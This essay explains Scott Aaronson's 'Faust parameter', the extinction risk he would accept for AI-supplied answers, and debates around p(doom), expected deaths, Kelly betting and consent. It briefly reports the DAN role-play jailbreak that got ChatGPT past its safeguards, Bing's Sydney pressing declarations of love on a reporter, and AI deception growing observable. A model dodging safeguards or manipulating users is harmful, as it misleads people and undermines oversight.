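# Scott Aaronson's Faust parameter: how much extinction risk to accept for the answers AI could give

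## Where the idea comes from: "Should GPT exist?"

A person's Faust parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term in *Should GPT exist?*, a post of 22 February 2023 on his blog Shtetl-Optimized, and wrote that his own value "might be as high as 0.02", or one in fifty. He did not define existential catastrophe. The phrase usually means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, and the neighbouring sentence suggests that he mainly had extinction in mind. The Faust parameter measures tolerance for risk, but some readers have confused it with p(doom), a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause such a catastrophe.

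### Aaronson and OpenAI

Aaronson holds a chair in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. The Texas Orator's *An Interview with Dr. Scott Aaronson* (2024) gives his fields as quantum computing and complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. In April 2023 he told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had approached him the previous spring because people there read his blog. They wanted him to take a year off to think about the foundations of AI safety. He first wondered why they would want a quantum computing theorist. He had studied AI for a year or two as a graduate student, around 2000, and found that machine learning rarely allowed clean mathematical answers to the questions he cared about.

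Aaronson accepted partly because OpenAI's models had amazed him, and partly because he thought AI safety researchers could at last find out when they were wrong. He had avoided the field for years because, in his view, the people who worried about AI doom had neither a mathematical theory nor data, and he thought scientific progress was almost impossible without one or the other. Now the public was using and misusing real systems, which provided data.

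Aaronson's main contribution at OpenAI was a scheme for watermarking text by hiding a statistical signal in a model's choice of words, so that machine-written passages can be detected later. The purpose was to discourage academic cheating and mass-produced propaganda. His version did not have to degrade the quality of the text, which many people found counterintuitive. OpenAI had not deployed it when he wrote the post.

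He wrote as someone inside the company whose product was in question. One reader commented that AI was the only subject on which Aaronson showed no hyperactive sense of doom, and also the one where thinking about risk was his job. Aaronson is also reluctant to make forecasts. When people ask him how soon AI will take over the world, he says that if he were good at that sort of thing, he would be an investor and a multi-billionaire. He could give the 0.02 figure without being good at forecasting because it concerns only his own preferences.

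### The calls to shut GPT down

ChatGPT had come out at the end of 2022, and about a hundred million people had signed up by the time of the post. It runs on GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. Users soon found they could get around its safeguards by telling it to play a character named DAN, for "Do Anything Now", who would explain why shoplifting is awesome. Then Microsoft added a GPT-based chat mode, codenamed Sydney internally, to its search engine Bing. In the week before the post, Sydney told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him, kept returning to the subject, and explained at length why his wife could not love him the way it did.

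For months people had been writing to Aaronson to say that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were risking the future of humanity. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers to make it behave, yet users could still put it into an "evil mode" by asking. The critics therefore saw little hope of controlling GPT-6 or GPT-7. Even a model that did not destroy the world on its own initiative might help someone build a biological weapon or start a nuclear war. They saw the existing safety measures as band-aids, perhaps worse than nothing if they made people complacent. In their view, the only measures that mattered were to stop developing these models or to withdraw them from public use until the critics were satisfied, even if that never happened.

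Aaronson asked whether GPT should exist at all. He divided the AI safety movement into an "ethics" camp, concerned with bias, misinformation and corporate greed, and an "alignment" camp, concerned with the destruction of all life on earth. He said the two generally despised each other, and he was struck that both were converging on the "neo-Luddite" position that generative AI should be shut down, or at least kept from the public and not made any bigger. That left moderates like him to oppose it.

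Aaronson had more respect for those who wanted GPT gone because it works too well, a position he considered consistent. He found it harder to see how GPT could be both a glorified autocomplete and terrifying, and he suspected that people who held both views thought ordinary users were too dim to be trusted with it. Some commenters found this unfair. One who worked in AI replied that his colleagues objected to companies overselling and abusing the technology, and had no contempt for its users.

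Aaronson disagreed with the critics in both camps "for now". He added that none of his colleagues at OpenAI had sneered at the shut-it-down position when he raised it with them. The best-known call for a halt, an open letter asking for a six-month pause, appeared in March 2023, a month after the post, and Aaronson replied to it separately. The Faust parameter was part of his answer to earlier, less organised demands.

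### Wonder, harm and the trouble with a ban

Curiosity and wonder were a central part of why Aaronson wanted language models in the world. For a million years, the only beings on earth capable of intelligent conversation had been primates of the genus *Homo*. Now there was a second kind, an "alien" of our own making, and he was eager to learn whatever he could from it. Its mistakes in arithmetic and logic only made it more interesting to him. He thought a machine that convincingly acted out jealousy and infatuation would be no less fascinating if it felt neither.

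Wonder alone can't settle the matter, because nuclear weapons also inspire awe and governments restrict them heavily. Aaronson replied by comparing the harm. Nuclear weapons kill millions of people, whereas ChatGPT, as far as he knew, had killed no one. The worst effects he could list were cheating on term papers, emotional distress and future shock. He asked whether wonder shouldn't outweigh fear until some concrete harm reached, say, 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters.

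The commenter FeepingCreature argued that a clean record is weak evidence about a danger that might arrive all at once. If AI were to improve very suddenly, the first harm to an actual person could be the extinction of everyone. Aaronson called that scenario utterly implausible. Anything that learns a skill needs feedback from the outside world, he said, even an AI learning to kill all humans, and the kinds of AI that work need far more trial and error than people do. He also told Filan that models would be bad at deception before they were good at it, and that people would be able to watch them improve. He did not deny that AI might someday destroy humanity, but his case for waiting depends much more on this expectation of warning than on the clean record so far.

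He also worried that if every sassy or confidently wrong answer were called a "dangerous alignment failure" that only removing the model could fix, the public would quickly stop taking such warnings seriously. He thought people would come to associate "AI safety" with elitist scolds who want to take a new toy away and keep it for themselves. Aaronson wanted to reserve the term "dangerous alignment failure" for cases where someone is actually harmed, or gets real help with something like fraud or propaganda.

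Aaronson also questioned how anyone would ban language models. Societies do restrict some peaceful technologies that many people want, such as human genetic enhancement and mind-altering drugs, but he thought the merits of those restrictions were debatable. Enforcement takes either government force, as in the War on Drugs with its surveillance and prisons, or a stable regime of firings, boycotts and shame. When people asked who gave OpenAI the right to unleash its models, he answered that one could ask the same about the printing press and the Internet, and could also ask what right anyone had to take the models away now. Tim McCormack, another commenter, thought a general ban was beside the point. The models were probably too large for the public to train and run, so OpenAI could simply license them more restrictively.

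### The wager

Aaronson introduced the Faust parameter when he turned from GPT as it was to what a GPT-7 or GPT-8 might do. He supposed that a language model smart enough to be truly terrifying must also be smart enough to prove deep theorems that people cannot. It might prove P≠NP, the conjecture that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. It might also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and implies that prime numbers are about as common as a simple random model predicts, up to ordinary statistical error. It might find the true quantum theory of gravity, explain what preceded the Big Bang, or help us understand consciousness and why there is anything at all. Aaronson asked his readers, "Be honest, wouldn't you like to find out?"

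Readers disputed the assumption that a dangerous model would also be a brilliant one. McCormack saw no reason to believe that a language model could ever prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Another commenter thought that a model could do enormous damage without any mathematical talent, as a skilled con artist does. Aaronson agreed with McCormack that proving the hypothesis would take a qualitative leap. But he repeatedly said that a model not smart enough to prove it also wouldn't be smart enough to invent nanotechnology that instantly wipes out the human race.

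That was reassuring in 2023 but no longer is, because in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used models from the AI company Anthropic to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the communities around Lean, a program for checking proofs, and its mathematical library had verified the result. The proof implies nothing about nanotechnology, since the conditional runs only one way, but nobody can use the conditional to dismiss the danger any longer. P≠NP is still open. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) called it the "Final Boss" of the mathematics people have cared about, and four days later, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he put his confidence that it is true at 96%.

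In the 2023 post, Aaronson first said he would not want the answers if the whole human race would die out immediately afterward. He then defined the parameter and wrote, "I confess that my Faust parameter might be as high as 0.02."

Aaronson hedged this sentence, though people remember it for its number. "I confess" makes it an admission about the risk he himself would accept, and he does not recommend the figure to anyone else. "Might be as high as" makes 0.02 the top of a range whose bottom he does not give, so reporting his Faust parameter as simply 2% makes it more definite than what he wrote. The definition also contains the proviso "insofar as the questions are answerable", so the bargain would not include an explanation of why there is something rather than nothing if no one could ever give one. It otherwise covers all of humanity's greatest questions, and everyone would get the answers.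 Aaronson did not derive the 0.02 from anything, and he did not say in the post that the actual risk from AI was below it.

The name refers to Faust, the scholar in German legend and in plays by Marlowe and Goethe who pledges his soul to the devil in return for knowledge and worldly pleasure. Faust risks only his own soul, but Aaronson's wager risks everyone's life, including the lives of people with no interest in questions like quantum gravity.

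### Nuclear power and "hold our fire"

Right after giving the 0.02 figure, Aaronson offered an example that he said he thinks about constantly. The activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt certain that they were saving the world. They could point to weapons proliferation, radioactive waste, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But by tying nuclear power up in bureaucracy and driving up its cost, he argued, they forced a greater reliance on fossil fuels and so created the conditions for today's climate catastrophe. He then added that if global warming turned out to be the only thing holding off another ice age, the activists would have saved civilization after all.

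The example supports humility about stopping a frightening technology, because stopping it has harmful effects that the people doing so may not see. But it gives no reason to think that a mistake about AI would be as survivable as a mistake about reactors, and the blogger Scott Alexander soon attacked this weakness. Commenters also questioned the history. One objected that Aaronson simply assumed things would have gone well with many more reactors, and another credited the early activists with helping to bring about the regulation needed for responsible use.

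Aaronson applied the same lesson about certainty to forecasts in general. He declined to endorse anyone's detailed scenario for the coming decades, utopian or apocalyptic, no matter how long or confidently they argued for it. He also did not think a world without advanced AI was safe. He had been pessimistic about climate change, war and the survival of liberal democracy since long before the recent advances in AI, and he wanted to see what happened when people tried AI on those problems. That is another reason to take the gamble, but the Faust parameter leaves it out because it counts only what people would learn.

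He closed by returning to the alien. It was growing more powerful by the day and fear of it was natural, he wrote, but it had not drawn a weapon, and until people learned more, "we should hold our fire". In 2025 he read a draft of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long argued that sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. In a post that shares the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson was still much less confident of doom than they were, but he now wanted governments to take a more cautious approach. By September 2026 he had written, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization in their lifetimes, and he himself wrong.

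## What the number measures, and how it differs from p(doom)

The Faust parameter is the probability of catastrophe at which a person switches from taking Aaronson's wager to refusing it. Someone who would take the wager at a 1% risk but refuse it at 5% has a parameter somewhere in between. At exactly that risk, they are indifferent between taking the wager and refusing it.

### The arithmetic of indifference

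Aaronson gave no formula. What follows is a reconstruction, and it supposes that people judge a gamble by its expected value: they multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Let S be the value of the human future if nobody learns the answers, K its value if everyone learns them, and C the value of whatever remains after a catastrophe. Taking the gamble at a risk p is then worth (1 − p)K + pC, and a person accepts as long as that is at least S. The highest risk that meets this condition is

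p* = (K − S) / (K − C)

The fraction is what the answers add to the future divided by the gap between the best outcome and the worst.

The units are arbitrary, so we can set C to 0 and S to 1, which simplifies the formula to p* = (K − 1)/K. A threshold of 0.02 then gives K = 1/0.98, or about 1.0204, so the answers add about 2% to the value of the human future. For someone who expects humanity to have another 50,000 good years and values each year equally, learning the answers would be worth about 1,000 extra years.

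A person who values the answers more or less than this will have a different threshold:

| Value of the future with the answers (K) | What the answers add | Highest acceptable risk (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.0204 | 2% | 2% |
| 1.1 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 900% | 90% |

For small gains, the threshold is almost equal to the gain. For larger gains it is noticeably smaller, and it never reaches 100%, however valuable the answers are. By this formula, someone who thinks the answers would double the value of the future should accept a 50% risk of extinction to get them. Plenty of people would refuse those odds whatever they stood to gain. Either they don't think anything could be that valuable, or they don't decide by expected value when extinction is a possible outcome.

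### What the definition leaves open

Aaronson's definition takes up half a sentence, and several things he left vague affect what a figure of 0.02 implies about a person's values.

The value that a threshold implies for the answers depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If it means extinction, C is plausibly 0. If it means a collapse that spares half the value of the future, C is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.02 implies that the answers add only about 1%. If it leaves people worse off than not existing, C is negative, and at a C of −1, for example, the same threshold implies that the answers add about 4%. In all these cases the answers are worth one forty-ninth of what the catastrophe would destroy, because a 2% risk means odds of 49 to 1 against it.

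The February post suggested that the number measures the risk of extinction. But twelve days later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson listed nuclear war, runaway climate change and the collapse of the world's ecosystems as possible causes of existential catastrophe. He also imagined survivors around a fire, arguing about what had ended civilization, so he seems to have used "existential catastrophe" loosely, to cover more than extinction.

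He also didn't specify whether 0.02 was the risk from the gamble alone or the total risk a person would accept. These differ because humanity faces some baseline risk of existential catastrophe even if nobody takes the gamble. Suppose that baseline is 10%. Adding an independent gamble with a 2% risk brings the total to 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or 11.8%. The increase is 1.8 percentage points rather than 2 because in some cases where the gamble goes wrong, something else would have destroyed humanity anyway.

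Aaronson almost certainly meant 0.02 as a ceiling on the risk from the gamble, not on total risk. He wrote that even before AI he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, so he would already have been far over a ceiling on total risk. So would anyone who believed in that 10%. When C is 0, an independent baseline risk doesn't change the threshold in the formula, because it reduces the value of accepting and the value of refusing by the same proportion.

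The prize is also vaguely defined. Most of Aaronson's examples were questions of pure theory, but he also listed how to build closed timelike curves (paths through spacetime that loop back into their own past), which could have practical uses. An AI that could answer all these questions would presumably also cure diseases and make people richer, but the definition leaves those benefits out unless "how do we cure cancer?" is one of humanity's greatest questions. If cures and wealth added another 10% to the value of the future, on top of 2% for the answers, K would be about 1.12 and the threshold about 10.7%. A person with a Faust parameter of 0.02 could therefore accept a much higher risk from AI as a whole without contradicting themselves.

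Refusing the gamble might also only delay the answers, since human scientists or safer machines could find them later. S would then already include most of the answers' value. Suppose the future lasts 10,000 years, the answers are worth the same each year people have them, and refusing delays them by a century. Refusing then loses only 1% of their value, which lowers a 2% threshold to 0.02%, or one in 5,000. That calculation suits someone who wants humanity to have the answers eventually. For someone who wants to read them personally, waiting a century is as bad as never finding out. Aaronson wrote that "we should all learn" the answers, and his readers in 2023 would naturally have taken "we" to include themselves.

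### How a tolerance became a forecast

A person's p(doom) is a belief about the world, and it can be badly wrong. Their Faust parameter measures how much risk they would accept for answers, so it depends on what they want. A reliable way to control powerful AI should lower everyone's p(doom), but it wouldn't make anyone less curious about what preceded the Big Bang. A person needs to compare the two numbers only when deciding whether to take the gamble. In the simplest case, they take it if they think its risk is below their Faust parameter.

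The confusion probably started there. Aaronson had argued in the same post for letting language models continue, so readers could infer that if he would accept at most a 2% risk and was willing to go on, he must think the risk was lower than that. The second comment under the post called his position inconsistent for roughly this reason. The commenter saw no reasonable way to put the probability of AI doom below 0.3 and asked Aaronson for an explicit lower bound. The inference was natural, since Aaronson had given a tolerance and no estimate, but it isn't strictly valid, because he had reasons for carrying on besides the answers AI could give.

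Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #2*, a roundup from early March 2023, correctly understood the parameter as the risk Aaronson would take to learn the answers. He said his own parameter would be "substantially higher" and that he would happily go ahead, carefully, if the risk were under 2%. It bothered him that Aaronson hadn't argued "why the risk is so low". Zvi had looked for a reason to lower his own estimate and found only lines like the one about the alien not having drawn a weapon. He wanted to know how Aaronson expected things to go, and hoped the answer wasn't that nobody is entitled to make such predictions.

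Elsewhere in the same roundup, Zvi imagined an all-knowing oracle telling him that AI, if built, had a 50% chance of wiping out everything of value. He would have considered that great news. So he was more willing to gamble than Aaronson and also far more worried, and the two are compatible.

Aaronson replied on 6 March that some people had taken the Faust parameter for his estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, "though I never actually said as much". He added that Zvi had asked him point-blank why he believed the probability was "merely" 2%. The "merely" was Aaronson's paraphrase. Zvi had complained about a missing argument and had not attributed a particular forecast to him, although his phrase "so low" implies that Aaronson had one.

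Aaronson pointed out that he had never given an estimate, then put the probability that the generative AI race would play a central causal role in the extinction of humanity at around 2%. He gave a similar probability, "maybe even a higher one", that it would play such a role in saving humanity. His 2% forecast matched the upper end of the risk he had said he would tolerate, which probably made the two numbers easier to confuse.

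This 2% does not show that Aaronson was exactly at his own indifference point. Zvi noticed in *AI #3* that it was an absolute probability. It included futures in which nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, so the risk if somebody does build it had to be higher. For example, if AGI were only 50% likely, a 2% overall chance that it kills everyone would mean a 4% chance if it is built. That conditional figure is the better one to compare with a Faust parameter, which concerns a gamble that somebody actually takes. Aaronson was also now counting the chance of saving humanity as a benefit, which the parameter leaves out.

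Zvi thought the disagreement was about the probability of extinction and hardly at all about how much risk to tolerate. He believed that he, Aaronson and Scott Alexander would all go ahead at a 1% risk, and that at 10% they would all wait until the odds were much better. He wrote that if he calculated a 2% risk, he would accept it and "throw a party". But even granting everything Aaronson believed about intelligence and morality, he estimated maybe a 25% chance that AI from the current race, if it came to exist, would play a central role in human extinction. Aaronson hadn't said in either post what he would do at 10%, so Zvi's account of their agreement is partly guesswork. Still, two people with the same tolerance would make opposite decisions if their estimates were that far apart.

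Later in the same post, Zvi compared other people's forecasts with the parameter. He wrote that very few AI experts put the risk below Aaronson's "'Faust' threshold of 2%", and cited a survey by the researcher Katja Grace with a median of 5% to 10%.

### What counts as AI doom

Aaronson cared more about the wording of the question than about his 2% answer. He would have given a much higher figure for the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from any cause, and AI had done nothing to reduce that figure. He also expected AI to have a part in everything people do from this decade on, so it would be among the causes of any catastrophe. He gave about 2% only for the chance that humanity would die out with the AI race playing a central role.

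Aaronson used American democracy to illustrate the problem. He wrote that one could plausibly argue AI had already brought it down, because Donald Trump might never have won in 2016 without Facebook's recommendation algorithm. Yet AI clearly wasn't the only factor in Trump's rise, and most people wouldn't call it the most important one. Aaronson expected that if civilization ever ended, AI's role would be just as debatable.

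The example works well for disasters with many causes, such as a war that people start on an AI's bad advice. It is less convincing for the scenario that most worried his critics, in which an AI kills everyone in pursuit of its own goals. The cause would be fairly clear in that case, so a forecast of it would not be hard to define, though it would still be hard to make.

Aaronson returned to the number in December 2023, in *On being wrong about AI*, after some of the more pessimistic rationalists had objected to a p(doom) of "merely" 2%. (The rationalists are a community that has worried about AI for many years, and Yudkowsky is its best-known figure.) Aaronson claimed to have used "a rigorous Bayesian methodology", taking the geometric mean of what his rationalist friends might consider sane, about 50%, and what all his other friends might, about 0.1%, so that both camps would sneer at him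 equally.

The arithmetic is correct, since the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and √(0.5 × 0.001) is about 0.022, or 2.2%. That result is equally far from both numbers as a ratio, with 50% about 22 times higher and 0.1% about 22 times lower. An ordinary average would have been about 25%, the figure Zvi had reached. Aaronson was joking, and nothing in the March post suggests that he had calculated his estimate this way. But he gave no serious derivation there either, and he had warned that any attempt might end in made-up numbers.

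In December Aaronson also described the 2% as his probability for the "paperclip-maximizer-like scenario". A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical AI that pursues a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, so single-mindedly that it destroys humanity. That scenario is narrower than his March wording, which could also have covered a plague that somebody engineered with a language model's help. His probability for an existential catastrophe with AI among its causes was much higher, but he thought a firm prediction would require working out what counts as a "critical causal role".

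Aaronson imagined humanity's last day, with the Internet full of articles about whether a president, Kim Jong Un or AdvisorBot-4 had decided to launch the missiles. He then invited readers to post their own p(doom) under any definition, as long as they stated it. The commenter Ernie Davis gave a probability of less than 0.01 that AI would be the primary driver of some apocalyptic scenario within the next 200 years.

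## Objections to accepting a 2% risk

Few people have argued about the Faust parameter itself. Most objections come from short comments left under Aaronson's February post during its first week. He replied to readers who doubted the value of AI-generated answers or wanted AI restricted, but not to those who counted the expected deaths or thought other people would tolerate less risk. Scott Alexander raised a separate objection in an essay on his blog. Academic work on AI and extinction includes a few figures that can be compared with 0.02.

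### Counting the expected deaths

One reader of Aaronson's post, in comment 86, multiplied the 2% risk by the world population and got 160 million expected deaths. The reader called that an order of magnitude worse than the Holocaust, which Aaronson had described as the central event in his mental life. Another reader, in comment 45, put the expected toll at two or three Second World Wars, before counting future lives, and added that anyone who finds such low probabilities hard to tell apart should round up.

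The sums are correct, and they usefully show that 2% is a larger risk than it sounds. Comment 86 suggested starting with the number of expected deaths and working back to the parameter, in the hope that any number above one would give Aaronson pause. A limit of one expected death would put the parameter at one in eight billion, and no country could build a road network under that rule. People accept some expected deaths in exchange for benefits, so the calculation has to include the benefit.

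Aaronson didn't reply, but someone defending him could apply the same wager to a single life. If the average person has 40 years left, a 2% risk of immediate death shortens their expected life by about 0.8 years, or ten months. The gamble is worth taking for anyone who values knowing the answers at least that much. Described this way, the trade no longer sounds monstrous, though many people would still refuse it.

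If eight billion people each took a separate 2% risk of death, about 160 million would die and the rest would live. But if the catastrophe in Aaronson's wager is extinction, either everyone dies or no one does. Extinction also prevents the birth of everyone who would have come later, so people who care about future generations will think 160 million deaths greatly understates the expected loss.

Extinction would prevent future generations from existing, but if the gamble paid off, they would have the answers too. If the answers improved each future life by the same proportion as a present one, counting future people would increase the possible loss and gain equally, so the highest acceptable risk would not change. It would be lower if later generations could have found the answers anyway.

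Success might also bring benefits other than knowledge. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people already die every day. At that rate, 160 million people die in about two years and seven months. Bostrom compares advanced AI to a risky operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

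In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching superintelligence then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If people gain only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

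Bostrom counts only people alive now, and this model compares launching immediately with never launching. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that concern for existing people could be one component of a fuller ethical view, and that its implications were worth working out. Olle Häggström was harsher in *Full speed ahead*, where he read Bostrom as arguing mostly for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

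*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs extinction against the economic gains from AI, finds a one-off risk of extinction acceptable only below 0.28%, about a seventh of Aaronson's 2%. In the same analysis, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, so extra consumption must add very little to welfare compared with staying alive.

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in 2024. According to Bostrom's summary, the best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and people can tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. That probably explains much of the gap between 0.28% and 97%, since living for centuries could justify a lot of extinction risk while being richer justifies little. If learning the answers is more like getting richer than like living longer, 2% is a high risk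 to accept for it.

### Betting everything

In his March 2023 essay *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, Scott Alexander agreed with Aaronson about nuclear power and thought housing was similar, since reviews meant to prevent harm had made homes scarce and expensive. He thought technology in general was a great bet, but he objected to the size of the stake when a technology could destroy the world. Most technologies fail in limited ways, so a society that loses one bet can learn from it and make another. Pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything, which he argued a sensible gambler never does, however good the odds. Alexander was answering the nuclear analogy rather than the figure of 0.02, but his argument would count against any Faust parameter above zero.

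The essay takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing repeated bets so that wealth grows fastest over time. For a bet that gains the amount staked with probability p and otherwise loses it, the rule is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of one's wealth. This is the fraction f that maximises p·ln(1 + f) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f), the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per round.

Under the rule, a gambler with a 98% chance of winning stakes 96% of their money. If they have $1,000, they bet $960, which leaves them with $1,960 after a win or $40 to start again with after a loss. Betting the whole $1,000 would leave them with $2,000 after a win, but a single loss would end the game. Someone who bets everything each time has the highest average wealth after any number of rounds, but that average comes from an ever smaller chance of an enormous fortune. Their chance of still being in the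 game is 49% after 35 rounds and 13% after 100.

The Kelly criterion applies imperfectly to extinction, because humanity can't stake 96% of its survival and keep the other 4% in reserve. Aaronson's wager also happens only once, and a rule for long-run growth is little help with a single bet. Taken literally, the criterion would rule out even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But refusing AI also leaves some chance of extinction, so both choices would score as infinitely bad and the criterion can't be used to choose between them.

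Some of Alexander's readers replied that AI research is a long series of smaller bets, and that people can stop if one goes badly. That works as long as people survive the early failures. Aaronson expected that they would, but Alexander's argument is about a bet that would cause extinction if it went badly.

Even so, the argument is a good warning against making a habit of such gambles. A civilisation that repeatedly took a 2% risk of extinction would probably be gone after 35 gambles. Similarly, if finding all the answers takes ten successive AI models, each with an independent 2% risk, the total risk is about 18%. To keep the total to 2%, each model could carry a risk of only about 0.2%. Aaronson's definition sets one probability against all of the answers, so 0.02 makes sense only as a limit on the risk of the whole project, rather than of each new model.

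### Deciding for everyone

The catastrophe in Aaronson's wager would happen to everyone, including people who would not accept a 2% risk. A mountaineer may accept a 2% chance of dying to reach a summit, but that doesn't entitle them to take a stranger along without asking. In comment 192 on Aaronson's post, a reader wrote that the vast majority of people do not care about P≠NP, the Riemann Hypothesis, or even more general questions of sentience and intelligence. The reader accepted that Aaronson was free to set his own number at 0.02, but thought the average over all people was probably more like 0.00002.

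That figure was a guess without data. It is a thousand times lower than Aaronson's and corresponds to about 160,000 expected deaths, slightly fewer than occur on an ordinary day. Another reader, SR, wrote in comment 89 that they would stop AI development if it meant a 2% chance of extinction and a 98% chance of utopia, though they would have welcomed full automation if there were no danger of extinction. Aaronson answered neither comment.

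People disagree just as widely when the benefits are larger. Häggström wrote that most people would reject even a 1% risk in exchange for the benefits Bostrom describes. One of his readers, puzzled by this, said they would certainly accept 1% and would seriously consider 20%.

| Whose figure | What people would gain | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Comment 192, guessing at the average person | The answers | 0.002% |
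| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Economic gains from AI | 0.28% |
| SR, in comment 89 | Utopia | Below 2% |
| Aaronson | The answers | Perhaps as high as 2% |
| A reader of Häggström | Cures for existing people | At least 1%, possibly 20% |
| Bostrom's simplest model | 20 more years of life | 33% |
| Bostrom's simplest model | A life expectancy of 1,400 years | 97% |

Bostrom's figures are the points at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and he doesn't claim that this is the only thing that matters.

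Even if people knew everyone's Faust parameter, they would have to agree on how to combine them. Suppose that in a group of a hundred people, ten have a Faust parameter of 0.02 and ninety would accept no risk. The average is 0.002, but a majority would vote against any gamble, and a rule requiring unanimous consent would also block it. Almost any group of this size would include someone who refuses, so requiring unanimity would in practice set the parameter at zero.

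Voting would not represent everyone with something at stake either. A defender of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* observed that voters and governments give little weight to people who may be born in the distant future, and relatively little to people living in other countries today.

Aaronson came closest to addressing consent in comment 157, replying to a reader who had defended restricting AI. He pointed out that a restriction is also a choice some people make on behalf of others, in this case that humanity should not even try to find out whether AI could solve its problems. He allowed that those people might be right, and that the Enlightenment urge to investigate everything might finally have reached its limit. But he found it hard to adopt that view while there was no evidence of serious harm.

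Aaronson is right that no policy on AI lets each person decide for themselves. But a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed if it turns out to be a mistake. Lifting the ban would come too late for anyone who had died in the meantime, which is a serious loss if AI could have saved them. The loss is much smaller if AI would only have told them the true theory of quantum gravity. So Aaronson's reply is a stronger defence of AI in general than of risking everyone's life for the answers.

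### Answers from a machine

The physicist Mateus Araújo would have turned down the answers even if they carried no risk. In comment 9 on Aaronson's post, he asked why anyone would want an AI to prove P≠NP, since the point of such puzzles is to solve them. In the best case, he thought, people would become bystanders in their own history. He later said he was proud of the theorems he had proved himself, and that getting the great answers from a machine would be like reading a spoiler for a film. He thought automation should take over boring work rather than the fun part.

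Another commenter, Colin Rosenthal, did not care whether the answers came from a person, an AI or an alien. He was never going to prove the Riemann Hypothesis himself, but he wanted to see a proof he could follow, or to learn what dark energy is.

Aaronson similarly replied that if discoveries are worthless unless we make them ourselves, then other people's discoveries should be worthless to us too. It seemed to him a kind of chauvinism to take pride in a stranger's proof because the stranger is human. Araújo preferred to call it humanism, since he took pride in quantum mechanics and rockets as achievements of mankind.

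Aaronson then argued that rejecting AI would not bring back the kind of science Araújo valued. Everyone would know that a machine could supply the answers, so research would become a sport like chess, played by people who had agreed not to use the machine. He suspected that Araújo really wished AI had never been possible. As a milder alternative to rejecting AI, Aaronson jokingly proposed a weekly AI Sabbath, when the law would require people to switch off the most powerful systems and remember how to live without them.

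Araújo replied that he only wished people were wise enough not to build the AI. Societies had held back from developing chemical and biological weapons as fully as they could have, he said, and nobody thought the world was worse for it. He also rejected the comparison with looking up an answer, because developing AI would irreversibly change the whole world.

Aaronson applied his view to his own career when he replied to Ernest Davis, an AI researcher who was bitterly disappointed by language models. He imagined a proof, by long and unilluminating calculation, that ordinary computers could efficiently do everything quantum computers can. The proof would make much of his life's work pointless and offend his sense of beauty, but he hoped he would still welcome it because it was true.

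Aaronson and Rosenthal have the better argument about most people, who already get nearly all their knowledge of the universe from strangers and could get it from a machine in the same way. Araújo is more persuasive about the few who make discoveries for a living. An AI that could settle P≠NP would also quickly solve their smaller problems, and the AI proofs of 2026 have brought that prospect much closer. But that harm would come from the AI's existence, whatever questions people asked it, so it falls outside the Faust parameter.

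How the answers arrive affects their value. Aaronson's bargain was that everyone should learn them, and people learn very little from a proof that no one can follow. SR quoted the statistician David Blackwell, who said he had never been interested in research, only in understanding, and that understanding something often meant working it out himself. SR expected people to keep doing mathematics for that reason. If they did, a machine's answers would lead to a good deal of human work.

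### Waiting for the answers

FeepingCreature, who had warned of a sudden catastrophe, also argued for delay in comment 8 on Aaronson's post. FeepingCreature shared Aaronson's amazement and hoped to keep playing with neural networks for many millions of years, so any attempt to hold back language models would be "at worst a small blip in a long future". FeepingCreature wanted to stop because humanity was not ready yet, and thought the technology need not be bad forever. According to comment 59, people can always try to learn new things, but only if they live long enough. Aaronson did not address delay in his reply to FeepingCreature.

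Someone could reply that people alive today may not have millions of years to wait. If they have 40 years left on average, then each year the world waits, a person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying without the answers, which is higher than the 2% risk in the gamble.

But the two losses differ greatly in size. Someone who dies during the wait would have died anyway and misses only the answers, which a person with a Faust parameter of 0.02 values at about 2% of the rest of their life. A year's delay therefore loses them about 2.5% of that 2%, or 0.05%. If a year of safety work cut the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1.9%, they should prefer to wait, even if they care only about themselves.

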